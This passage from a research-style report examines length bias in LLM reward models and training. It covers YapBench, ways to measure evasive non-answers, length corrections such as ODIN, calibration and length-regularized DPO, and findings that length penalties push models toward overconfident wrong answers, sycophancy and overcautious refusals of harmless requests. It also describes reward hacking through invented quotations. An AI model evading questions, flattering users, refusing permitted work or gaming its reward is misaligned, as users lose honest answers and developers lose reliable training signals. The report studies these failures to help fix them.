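Other questions do have an obvious minimum length. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. There are 60 unclear or empty messages, where the model should ask what the user means or just acknowledge the message, 126 simple factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that would still be correct, clear and sufficient. The score is the number of extra characters:

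excess = max(0, length of reply − length of shortest sufficient reply)

YapBench takes the median excess for each type of prompt, then averages the three medians. Borisov and colleagues published results for 76 models in January 2026, including these:

| Median extra characters | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
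| Kimi K2 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| o3 | 96.5 | 47 | 109.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were by far the oldest models in the table, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the least excess length of all 76. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models. Models also differed in where they padded. GPT-5.2 was fairly brief with facts and code but wrote long replies to unclear messages.

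Responses to these questions could be longer than necessary and still give a clear answer. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with one word, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 named Jupiter in the first sentence and then added facts about its size. This is some evidence that newer models add padding to an answer rather than replace the answer with padding, but only for undisputed questions that almost every model can answer.

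YapBench can't detect a missing answer, because it measures only length. Borisov and colleagues did not check whether replies were correct, because they considered the factual and coding prompts trivially easy. The shortest sufficient reply to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "I don't know." also has 13, so it would get a perfect score.

The problem is worse for a disputed question. If YapBench included the question of whether nuclear power is deadlier than coal, the shortest sufficient reply would be "No." The replies from the opening example would then score as follows, with "It depends." added for comparison:

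| Reply | Characters | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| "It depends." | 11 | 8 |
| Open refusal | 89 | 86 |
| Direct answer with death rates | 149 | 146 |
| Survey | about 700 | about 700 |

The survey does worst, as it should. But the direct answer does worse than both "It depends" and the refusal, because its death rates count as excess. A developer who trained a model to minimize this score could end up with shorter non-answers. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail is useful, so that the benchmark doesn't reward extreme brevity. They also plan to add questions built on a false claim, which the model should briefly correct. These questions would come closer to testing whether a model gives a verdict, if someone also checked the answers.

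### Measuring non-commitment directly

A direct measure of padded non-answers would use questions that have a well-supported answer and sort the replies into four groups: a correct verdict, a wrong verdict, an open refusal or admission of ignorance, and none of these. The last group contains the padded non-answers, along with short evasions such as "It depends." Reporting its share would reveal differences that a win rate hides. For example, two models could each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but on the remaining 30, one guesses wrongly while the other surveys the possible answers without choosing one. Users would want to know which model guesses, and a leaderboard that counted only missing verdicts would rank that model higher.

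The same labels could show whether voters care about verdicts. An analyst would add one more term to the regression:

δ × (verdict in A − verdict in B)

Here a reply counts as 1 if it contains a verdict and 0 if it doesn't. If δ were 0.5, a reply with a verdict would beat an otherwise equal reply without one 62% of the time. A value near zero would mean that voters ignore verdicts, and a negative value would mean that they prefer non-answers. Including δ would also improve the estimate for length if long replies omit the verdict more often, because a regression without it would mix the effects of length and not answering.

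The final score should keep the term for how committed a reply is, unlike the term for length. Setting the commitment term to zero would estimate how models would do if their replies were equally committed, which would remove the credit for answering.

LMSYS suggested something close to this in 2024, when it said that style features could include common refusal words or anything else a model can extract from the text. A padded non-answer usually has no refusal words, so a model would have to check each reply for a verdict. That is possible but unreliable. The system that sorted politicians' answers mistook about one in five ambivalent replies for clear ones, so a leaderboard would need people to check a sample of the model's labels.

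*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short, and proposed scoring each quality separately. Separate scores noticeably improved model judges' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. Explicitly asking a judge whether a reply commits to an answer might also help, but the study did not test this.

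The leaderboards described here don't report such a measure. AlpacaEval corrects for length, Scale AI corrects for length, formatting and loading time, and YapBench counts characters. AbstentionBench records when models withhold a definite answer, but it puts honest admissions of ignorance and evasive partial replies in the same category.

Arena's list of changes up to late October 2026 doesn't include a measure of non-commitment either. The nearest addition is its Alignment Index, introduced that month to track failures in agents' work, including unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", which presumably means presenting unfinished work as finished. A padded non-answer is similar, but the index covers only agent sessions, so it would not catch a chat assistant that described the dangers of coal and nuclear power without saying which was deadlier.

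## Which training methods shorten answers without losing content?

Several training methods shorten replies with little or no measured loss of quality, and some also raise win rates. But most correct only for length. They could shorten the survey of coal and nuclear power, or stop it from scoring higher than a short direct answer, without rewarding the policy for adding a verdict. Two approaches correct for more than length: retraining a reward model to penalize vagueness, and using a reward based on checking the answer.

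Developers can change the preference pairs, the reward model's scores or the objective that the policy maximizes. Much of the best-known work dates from 2024 and used small models that are now very old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. Readers can still use the formulas to work out what each method can and can't correct.

### Adding pairs in which the vague reply loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models by adding edited pairs of replies to the training data. To target vagueness, they took existing pairs in which neither reply was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected reply to make it vague, and kept the original chosen reply as the preferred one. They did the same for length, lists, jargon and flattery, and mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

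The edited reply was already the worse of the two before the edit made it vaguer. The reward model therefore learns most from a new pair when the added vagueness would otherwise have raised that reply's score above the better one's.

Reward-model disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. One likely reason is that people's preferences about length were less one-sided. They chose the longer reply in about a third of the length pairs, so a reward model that switches to the shorter reply will often disagree with them.

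The retraining slightly increased disagreement with people on two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before retraining, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and flattery less than people did, so training them against these features moved them further from people's preferences. Before using this method, a developer has to check that the target feature is a fault.

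Scores on the original RewardBench barely changed, which suggests little accuracy was lost. But Bharadwaj and colleagues used this test instead of training a policy, so their results don't show how much shorter or more specific a policy's replies would become.

### Giving length its own score

The method in *ODIN* trains a reward model with two outputs, or heads, and later discards one of them. The quality head gives a score Q and the length head a score L. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the rater's choice:

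P(A beats B) = sigmoid((Q(A) + L(A)) − (Q(B) + L(B)))

Nothing in this formula forces the heads to specialize, so the training loss has two more terms:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

|w_Q · w_L|

The first is lowest when Q is unrelated to length and L follows it perfectly. The second pushes the two heads' weight vectors, w_Q and w_L, toward being perpendicular, so that the heads use different features of the reply. The policy then trains on Q alone.

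The researchers tested this on conversations from OpenAssistant, where raters preferred the longer reply in 66% of the test pairs. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. On pairs where the rater preferred the shorter reply, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. That is still below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because Q kept some features that are common in longer replies.

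*ODIN* compares policies at matched lengths because its GPT-4 judge was itself biased. At about 230, 245 and 260 tokens, policies trained on Q and policies trained on an ordinary reward model scored about the same on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Eight college students, told to consider directness and brevity among other qualities, preferred replies from the policies trained on Q at every length. So the main benefit was better replies of a given length. The starting model averaged 220 tokens, and none of these policies wrote less.

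### Subtracting the average score at each length

A developer who already has a reward model can correct its scores without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias from the average score of replies with similar lengths, then subtract it:

corrected gap = (r(A) − r(B)) − (average score near A's length − average score near B's length)

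In practice they use a regression that gives more weight to replies closer in length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

In the opening example, the survey scored 2.0 and the direct answer 1.2. Suppose responses as long as the survey average 1.9, and responses as long as the direct answer average 1.4. Subtracting these averages from the scores cuts the gap from 0.8 to 0.3, which lowers the survey's chance of winning from 69% to 57%. The survey still leads because the reward model also rewarded something other than its length, such as its five headings.

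Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to train Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model had written five replies to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed the pairs for DPO. They compared their method with a simpler one that subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. These are averages over the four combinations of two language models and two reward models:

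| | Before DPO | DPO, original scores | DPO, penalty per character | DPO, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 35.4% | 52.2% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| Average reply (characters) | 1,744 | 2,328 | 1,726 | 1,826 |
| Average score on eight benchmarks | 63.2 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 60.7 |

Calibration produced replies that were 22% shorter than those from ordinary DPO and had a higher win rate. Ordinary DPO lowered benchmark scores by 4.3 points, and calibration recovered 1.8 of those points.

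The simple penalty did nearly as well here, but it is harder to tune because reward models use different scales. Huang and colleagues also had reward models rank 184 language models and compared their rankings with AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking. The penalty cut the correlation for one reward model from 0.89 to 0.72 and had almost no effect on another. Calibration raised both correlations above 0.91.

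The weak point of calibration is its main assumption, that replies of all lengths are equally good on average. If longer replies are often more informative, as the French votes suggest for short answers, the correction also removes credit they deserve. Huang and colleagues allow for this by subtracting only part of the estimated bias, but someone still has to choose the constant that sets how much to subtract.

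### Removing length from the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues point out that calibration may not work well for choosing among replies to a single prompt, because it pools replies to many prompts. They instead remove an internal representation of length from the reward model.

A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, h, just before its last layer computes the score. Fein and colleagues found the direction for length, p, in the same way as the one for doubt, this time by comparing verbose and concise correct solutions to math problems and rescaling the difference to length one. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along p:

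h_new = h − (p · h) p

In two dimensions, with p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the product p · h is 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. If the last layer only multiplies h by a set of weights w, the score changes by −(p · h)(w · p). This also corrects for length, but it uses the reward model's internal measure of verbosity instead of a token count.

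This correction can lower or raise the correlation between reward and length. It cut the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 in DeBERTa, the older model that favored long replies. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalized verbose math solutions, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. A policy trained on the corrected Skywork model might therefore write longer answers, which is appropriate if the original penalty was too large.

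Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on average. Fein and colleagues had the reward models pick the best of 64 replies, but did not train policies. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length among replies to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. The method did better than Huang and colleagues' calibration on both measures. On math problems, the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

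### Charging the policy for each token

The most direct approach is to subtract a cost from the reward for each token:

adjusted reward = r − α × number of tokens

Singhal and colleagues' early attempts at a length penalty had mixed results. In *ODIN*, a length penalty improved the balance between length and quality, but less than the separate heads did.

DPO has no explicit reward from which to subtract this cost. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore put the adjusted reward into the formula for the ideal policy and worked backwards to a new DPO loss:

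loss = −log sigmoid(m + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

Here m is the quantity in ordinary DPO, β times how much more training has raised the log probability of the chosen reply than that of the rejected one. The plus sign penalizes length because it makes the loss smaller when the chosen reply is longer, so the policy learns less from that pair.

At the start of training, m is zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α at 0.01, a pair gets a weight of 1 − sigmoid(1), or 0.27, if the chosen reply is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which raters preferred the shorter reply.

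Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO loss and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogue data, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, but ordinary DPO produced replies about twice as long as either. The new loss kept replies much closer to the starting model's length, with no statistically significant change in win rates as judged by GPT-4. Its win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogue and almost 15% higher on summaries than those of ordinary DPO runs kept equally short by a stronger KL penalty. The KL penalty limits all drift from the starting model, including useful changes, while the length term leaves the model free to change in other ways.

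In one longer run, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of replies within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The length-regularized policy improved throughout two passes and finished with a higher win rate and replies a little over half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO learned length first and then failed to learn subtler preferences. The result is more impressive because GPT-4, the judge, favors longer replies.

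*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another modified DPO loss, which made outputs 10% to 40% shorter while improving performance.

### Dividing the loss by a constant

Some lengthening comes from the training algorithm itself, even when the reward has no length bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced it to a division in GRPO. The algorithm spreads each reply's advantage, meaning its lead or deficit against the group average, over the reply's tokens:

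weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the reply

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1 and each advantage is divided by the answer's length, every token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.01, while every token of a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Among correct answers, it encourages short ones more strongly. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when the training data included wrong answers than when it had only correct ones.

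Liu and colleagues divide by a constant instead, such as the maximum reply length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems both ways. With ordinary GRPO, replies kept growing even after the reward had almost stopped improving. The corrected version prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting reasoning performance. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that switching to the corrected loss did not change the pattern of performance. All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues list had the same fault.

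Dividing by a constant instead of response length in GRPO doesn't always work against a padded non-answer. Suppose a learned reward model scores a 150-token non-answer one point above the group average and a 30-token direct answer one point below it. Ordinary GRPO gives each token in the non-answer a weight of 1/150 and each token in the direct answer a weight of −1/30. Dividing by a constant makes the two weights equal in size, so the non-answer's influence on the update grows fivefold relative to the direct answer's. If the non-answer instead receives a failing reward, the change strengthens the penalty against it.

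Liu and colleagues also stop dividing the advantage by the spread of scores in the group. That division lets a tiny bonus for answers that survey a topic count almost as much as a large one, so removing it should help against padded non-answers.

### Letting the question decide how much length matters

A single correction for every prompt can also go too far. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a request to explain something "like I'm five" calls for a longer answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy needs only a short one. Their reward model has separate quality and length heads, like the one in *ODIN*, but keeps both. A third head reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

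score = Q(reply) + g(prompt) × L(reply)

Reward models were trained on WebGPT's comparisons, and each was then used to train a policy with PPO. GPT-4o compared each policy's replies with those from the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model, and could call a tie.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when raters preferred the longer reply | Accuracy on other pairs | Average reply (tokens) | Wins / losses against uncorrected |
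|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| Separate heads, length discarded | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

Balancing the data made replies much shorter than the starting model's average of 198 tokens and reduced wins the most. Discarding the length head lowered accuracy by 4.3 points here, compared with 0.9 in the original study. Reward models trained on WebGPT seem to learn little besides length, which may be why the drop was larger.

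The adaptive model had the highest accuracy and the most wins. But Bu and colleagues sorted pairs by whether raters had preferred the longer or the shorter reply, not by what the question required. Any model that favors length less will tend to do worse where raters preferred the longer reply and better where they preferred the shorter one, so accuracy on the two groups can't establish that some questions need long answers.

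Better support comes from four Reddit advice forums, including ones on baking and legal problems. The link between length and people's ratings varied by forum, and the adaptive model's reliance on length matched this variation more closely than the other models' did. But four forums is a small sample, and GPT-4o may have favored the adaptive policy partly because that policy's replies were longer than those from the other corrected models.

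This flexibility has a risk for disputed questions. People often answer them at length, so the prompt head might learn to give length more weight there. The coal survey could then keep its length bonus on the kind of question where padding is hardest to notice.

### What each method does to a survey without a verdict

Two comparisons distinguish shortening a survey from penalizing it for lacking a verdict. One compares the survey with the short direct answer, and the other compares it with a reply of the same length that makes the same five points but ends by saying coal is far deadlier. None of these studies ran the comparisons, so the table gives the change that each method's formula implies.

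| Method | Survey against short direct answer | Survey against equally long reply with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs against vagueness | Survey probably loses ground | Survey may lose ground if the verdict makes the other reply seem more specific |
| Separate heads, length discarded | Survey loses its length bonus | No intended change |
| Calibration by length | Survey loses its length bonus | No change |
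| Removing the length direction | Survey loses a length bonus or recovers from a length penalty | Little change expected |
| Token penalty or length-regularized DPO | Survey loses ground | No change |
| GRPO with a constant divisor | Depends on whether the survey scored above its group's average | No change in score |
| Adaptive length correction | Depends on the question | No intended change |
| Reward for a correct final answer | Survey gets 0, direct answer gets 1 | Survey gets 0, other reply gets 1 |

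As in length-controlled evaluation, a correction based only on length adjusts equally long replies in the same way, so the outcome still depends on whether the original reward model gave higher scores to replies that included the verdict.

A token penalty also applies to the verdict. With α at 0.01, a six-token verdict such as "So coal is far deadlier" lowers the reward by 0.06. If including the verdict doesn't raise the reward model's score and β is 0.1, the penalty alone multiplies the odds of leaving it out by exp(0.06 / 0.1), or about 1.8. The penalty would be larger for each of the survey's five bullet points, but the coverage they add may raise the score enough to offset it.

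The last row of the table describes the reward that Liu and colleagues used for math. It directly rewards giving an answer, because it is 1 if the reply contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For rewards that combine correctness with other parts, Verma (2026) similarly recommends making the other parts depend on correctness if a model learns to exploit them. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes one run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

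Such rewards require a known answer. A developer could supply one for the coal question, but not for a question whose answer depends on the user's values. For such a question, the check would have to accept a conditional answer, such as the scholarship reply that named a winner for each priority.

Edited pairs could also train the reward model to penalize a missing verdict, without a checker at training time. A developer could take a good reply, replace its verdict with an equally long sentence saying the answer depends on many factors, and label the original as the winner. Length, coverage and formatting would stay the same, so the reward model would have to learn from the verdict. But if every original verdict were correct, the reward model might learn to favor any confident conclusion. The data would also need pairs in which a correct verdict beats a wrong one, and pairs in which an honest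 "nobody knows" beats a guess.

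## What does training exploit once length is penalized?

After a developer penalizes length, a policy can still raise its score through any other feature the reward model favors. In the most direct experiment on this, reported in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a length penalty made a small model's replies shorter, slightly more confident and much less accurate. The paper's title refers to the general pattern, in which a developer removes a reward's reliance on one feature and training exploits another instead.

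### Why the pressure moves

Longer replies tend to express less confidence, because caveats add length and models often write more when they are unsure. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of a reply for the length of a 100-token paragraph of caveats and subtracts 0.3 for the doubt it expresses. Suppose also that half of the starting model's replies include such a paragraph, and that β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1. The table shows how often the ideal policy would include the paragraph.

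| Reward | Net effect of the caveats on the score | Replies with caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | −0.1 | 27% |
| Length bonus removed | −0.3 | 5% |
| Length bonus replaced by an equal penalty | −0.5 | 0.7% |

The reward model penalizes expressions of doubt by the same amount in every row. The length bonus had offset most of that penalty, so a developer who removes only the bonus also removes most of the caveats from the trained model's answers, including those that warned users about real uncertainty.

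*Reward Bias Substitution* derives a formula for a simplified case in which the features follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

change in confidence = −(ρ × a) / β

ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's replies, and a is the length bonus that the developer removes. If longer replies sound less confident, ρ is negative and removing the bonus raises confidence. With ρ at −0.5, a at 0.1 and β at 0.1, confidence rises by half a standard deviation.

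The formula has no term for how much confidence raises the reward model's score, so a rise in confidence after a length penalty doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting a reward for confidence. Shorter replies may sound more confident simply because they contain fewer caveats.

### A penalty of up to eight points per 100 tokens

The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At each setting, they ran training four times with different random seeds, for 600 steps each. At the highest setting, cutting 25 tokens from a reply raised its reward by 2 points.

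They then gave each trained model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the answers against the reference answers. The researchers also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
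| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at about the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. At λ = 8, every change except the one on MMLU was statistically significant. At λ = 4, the changes were smaller, and four runs were too few to confirm them.

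The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence accounts for the rest. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

The steady MMLU score suggests that the model kept its knowledge. But an MMLU answer is a single letter, so a habit of writing less would do little to lower the score.

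### Was confidence what the policy exploited?

The researchers classify the result as harmful bias substitution because a second feature changed and accuracy fell. Their explanation is plausible, since reward models tend to penalize stated doubt and a length penalty adds to the incentive to omit it. But they did not test whether the trained policies earned their reward through confidence. They suggest checking whether the reward model gives more confident replies higher scores after controlling for length, and expect that it does.

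Without that check, the result could also be mainly overcorrection, where the penalty removes something useful and quality falls without any new exploit. At λ = 8, the penalty made replies much shorter than the starting model's, so it did more than undo the lengthening from training. The policy may have lost useful steps toward an answer, and the small rise in confidence may have been a side effect.

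The reward model also rewards other features that training could exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a separate audit of Skywork-Llama-8B, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), which rewrote replies without changing their length. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favored 10 that a stronger model judge marked down. These included a made-up quotation from a named official, invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. A length penalty does not remove these rewards, and the GRPO experiment did not track these features.

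The study was also limited to one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, with replies capped at 256 tokens during training. A larger model, or one trained on longer replies, might cut something else.

### Refusals and agreement are other candidates

An earlier experiment with the same kind of penalty had a different result. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Miao and colleagues (2025) used PPO with a length penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 still rated the replies worse late in training, and the remaining fault was overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not measure whether they were more common than without the penalty.

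A reward model can shift in the same direction before anyone trains a policy on it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which *Reward Bias Substitution* also covers, reweighted preference pairs to reduce a reward model's biases. Accuracy on the easy questions about when to refuse fell by 44 points. The researchers traced the drop to giving less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful reply had beaten a short refusal, which shifted the reward model towards short refusals of harmless requests.

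Agreement with the user is a third feature that training might exploit. The researchers who ran the GRPO experiment analyzed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Disagreeing politely takes more words, so a length penalty could favor agreement.

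The GRPO experiment showed no sign of this. When a user questioned a correct answer, the model abandoned it 58% of the time with no length penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. But the model already did so 65% of the time before training, so it had little room to get worse.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of prompts and replies, measuring whether its scores still correlate with length and whether it still picks the better reply. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such measurement can always distinguish a real repair from a substitution or an overcorrection.

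The proof uses a reward that adds up length, confidence and true quality, though only quality matters to the user. The repair removes length from the reward. On the test set the three features are unrelated, so the repair looks perfect. The developer then uses the repaired reward to train four starting models that differ only in how length relates to confidence and quality in their replies.

The table follows the proof with β = 1, but reverses the sign of the correlation with confidence so that confidence rises. It shows changes relative to training on the unrepaired reward.

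| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence also shifts |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same test replies, reward model and repair, so any score computed from them is the same too. Knowing the true quality of every test reply wouldn't help predict the outcome, because the outcome depends on replies outside the test set.

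A second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by training one policy on the original reward and one on the repaired reward, then measuring true quality and every unwanted feature in both policies' replies. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is hard to apply because a developer rarely has a measure of true quality and can't list every feature that a policy might exploit.

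Fixed tests are still useful, even though the first theorem shows that they can fail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-N results and 0.61 with the quality of PPO results. A developer can therefore use a fixed test to discard bad reward models, but not to confirm that a repair worked.

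Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena avoid part of the problem because they compare the policies' own replies, but they don't report how features such as confidence changed.

### Two published repairs, tested again

The researchers also re-tested two repairs on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the average score at each length. Fein and colleagues' own method, which three of the researchers also worked on, removes the direction for length from a reward model's activations. A small Llama model wrote 64 replies to each prompt, and the researchers selected the reply that each reward model scored highest, both before and after each repair.

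Across all prompts together, calibration cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, which looks like a success. But best-of-N selection compares replies to the same prompt, and there the results were much worse:

| Reward model | Correlation within a prompt, before | After calibration | Length-controlled win rate over the unrepaired model | Math accuracy, before and after |
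|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After calibration, all four newer models penalized length on these general requests, and three models' scores were more strongly linked to length than before. On math problems, all five models made the opposite error and favored longer solutions.

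A likely reason is that calibration pools different prompts, which Fein and colleagues had warned about. Some requests call for long replies that happen to score well, while hard math problems may lead to long solutions that score badly. Calibration treats both patterns as length bias.

The harm was mostly small. The win rates were all within two points of an even split, and the largest loss was 3.6 points of math accuracy with the AllenAI model. The researchers also didn't tune the calibration strength for each reward model.

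Removing the length direction again improved the win rate for four of the five reward models, but the AllenAI model's win rate was 46.2%, a bigger loss than calibration caused for any of the five. Neither re-test measured confidence or any other feature besides length, so the losses could come from either substitution or overcorrection.

### Thirty repairs, none fully checked

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 works on correcting biases in preference training and finds that none reports enough evidence to show a real repair. In five, quality falls in at least one setting, though for two of them this appears only in the re-tests above. Another twelve report better policies but don't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the repair's effect on policy quality.

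Many of the repairs probably improved the replies, and the twelve have evidence of that. But none of the 30 measured how confident the trained policy sounded, which is what changed in the GRPO experiment. Only one is listed as tracking refusals of harmless requests, and its repair raised the refusal rate by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

The survey also disputes Park and colleagues' finding that their length term for DPO did not significantly change win rates. On summaries, at one setting of β, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%, a drop the researchers estimate was significant. But each setting had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the drop.

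### What could a shortened survey become?

A length penalty on the survey of coal and nuclear power could produce several quite different replies. These three are invented, and each has ten words:

| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| "No, coal kills far more people per unit of electricity." | Good direct answer |
| "Yes, nuclear kills far more people per unit of electricity." | Short overconfident claim |
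| "It depends on which risks you weigh and how heavily." | Short evasion |

All three have nearly the same token count, so a developer who sees only that replies became shorter can't tell which one the policy has learned to produce.

Of the possible exploits, the GRPO experiment most supports overconfident claims, because the penalized models were wrong more often while stating higher confidence. But it did not measure verdicts. TriviaQA questions have short, undisputed answers, which leave a model less room to evade than disputed questions would. The researchers also asked for a probability with each answer, which encourages a model to commit.

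The experiment doesn't rule out evasion even on trivia, because the researchers did not count refusals. They think refusals are unlikely to have increased, partly because the grader compared each reply with a known answer, but a refusal would have been counted as an error. The high stated confidence is better evidence against frequent refusals, because a model that declined to answer would be unlikely to report an 84% chance of being right.

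The evidence that a length penalty leads to short evasions is weaker. The closest example is the overcautious refusals in Miao and colleagues' work, but an open refusal is not an evasion. None of these experiments shows that a length penalty produces more good direct answers, though it could on questions where the policy can answer correctly and the reward model scores correct verdicts higher.

A moderate penalty might not change the kind of reply. At λ = 8 the average reply was 17% shorter than without a penalty. A cut of that size would remove about one of the survey's five bullet points and leave the evasive last sentence unchanged.

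### How to check a repair

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends that anyone proposing a repair do the following:

- **Examine a policy's replies.** Train a policy on the repaired reward, or use it for best-of-N selection, and report how quality changed.
- **Track other features.** Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whichever one the repair targets.
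- **Compare replies to the same prompt.** A correlation across all prompts can hide what training responds to.
- **Report the spread of the scores.** Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β.
- **Use at least two unrelated starting models.** The same repair can help one and harm another.
- **Try a weaker repair if quality falls.** If a partial correction improves quality, the full one was too strong. If none does, the repair may be removing something useful.
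- **Use an independent judge.** A judge with the same criteria as the reward model may share its mistakes.

A repair that passes has kept training from replacing length with another measured feature, but training may still exploit features that no one measured. The GRPO experiment meets only some of the listed requirements because it used a single starting model.

To measure padded non-answers, a developer would also need to track the verdict, by applying the four-way count suggested earlier to replies from policies trained with and without the repair.
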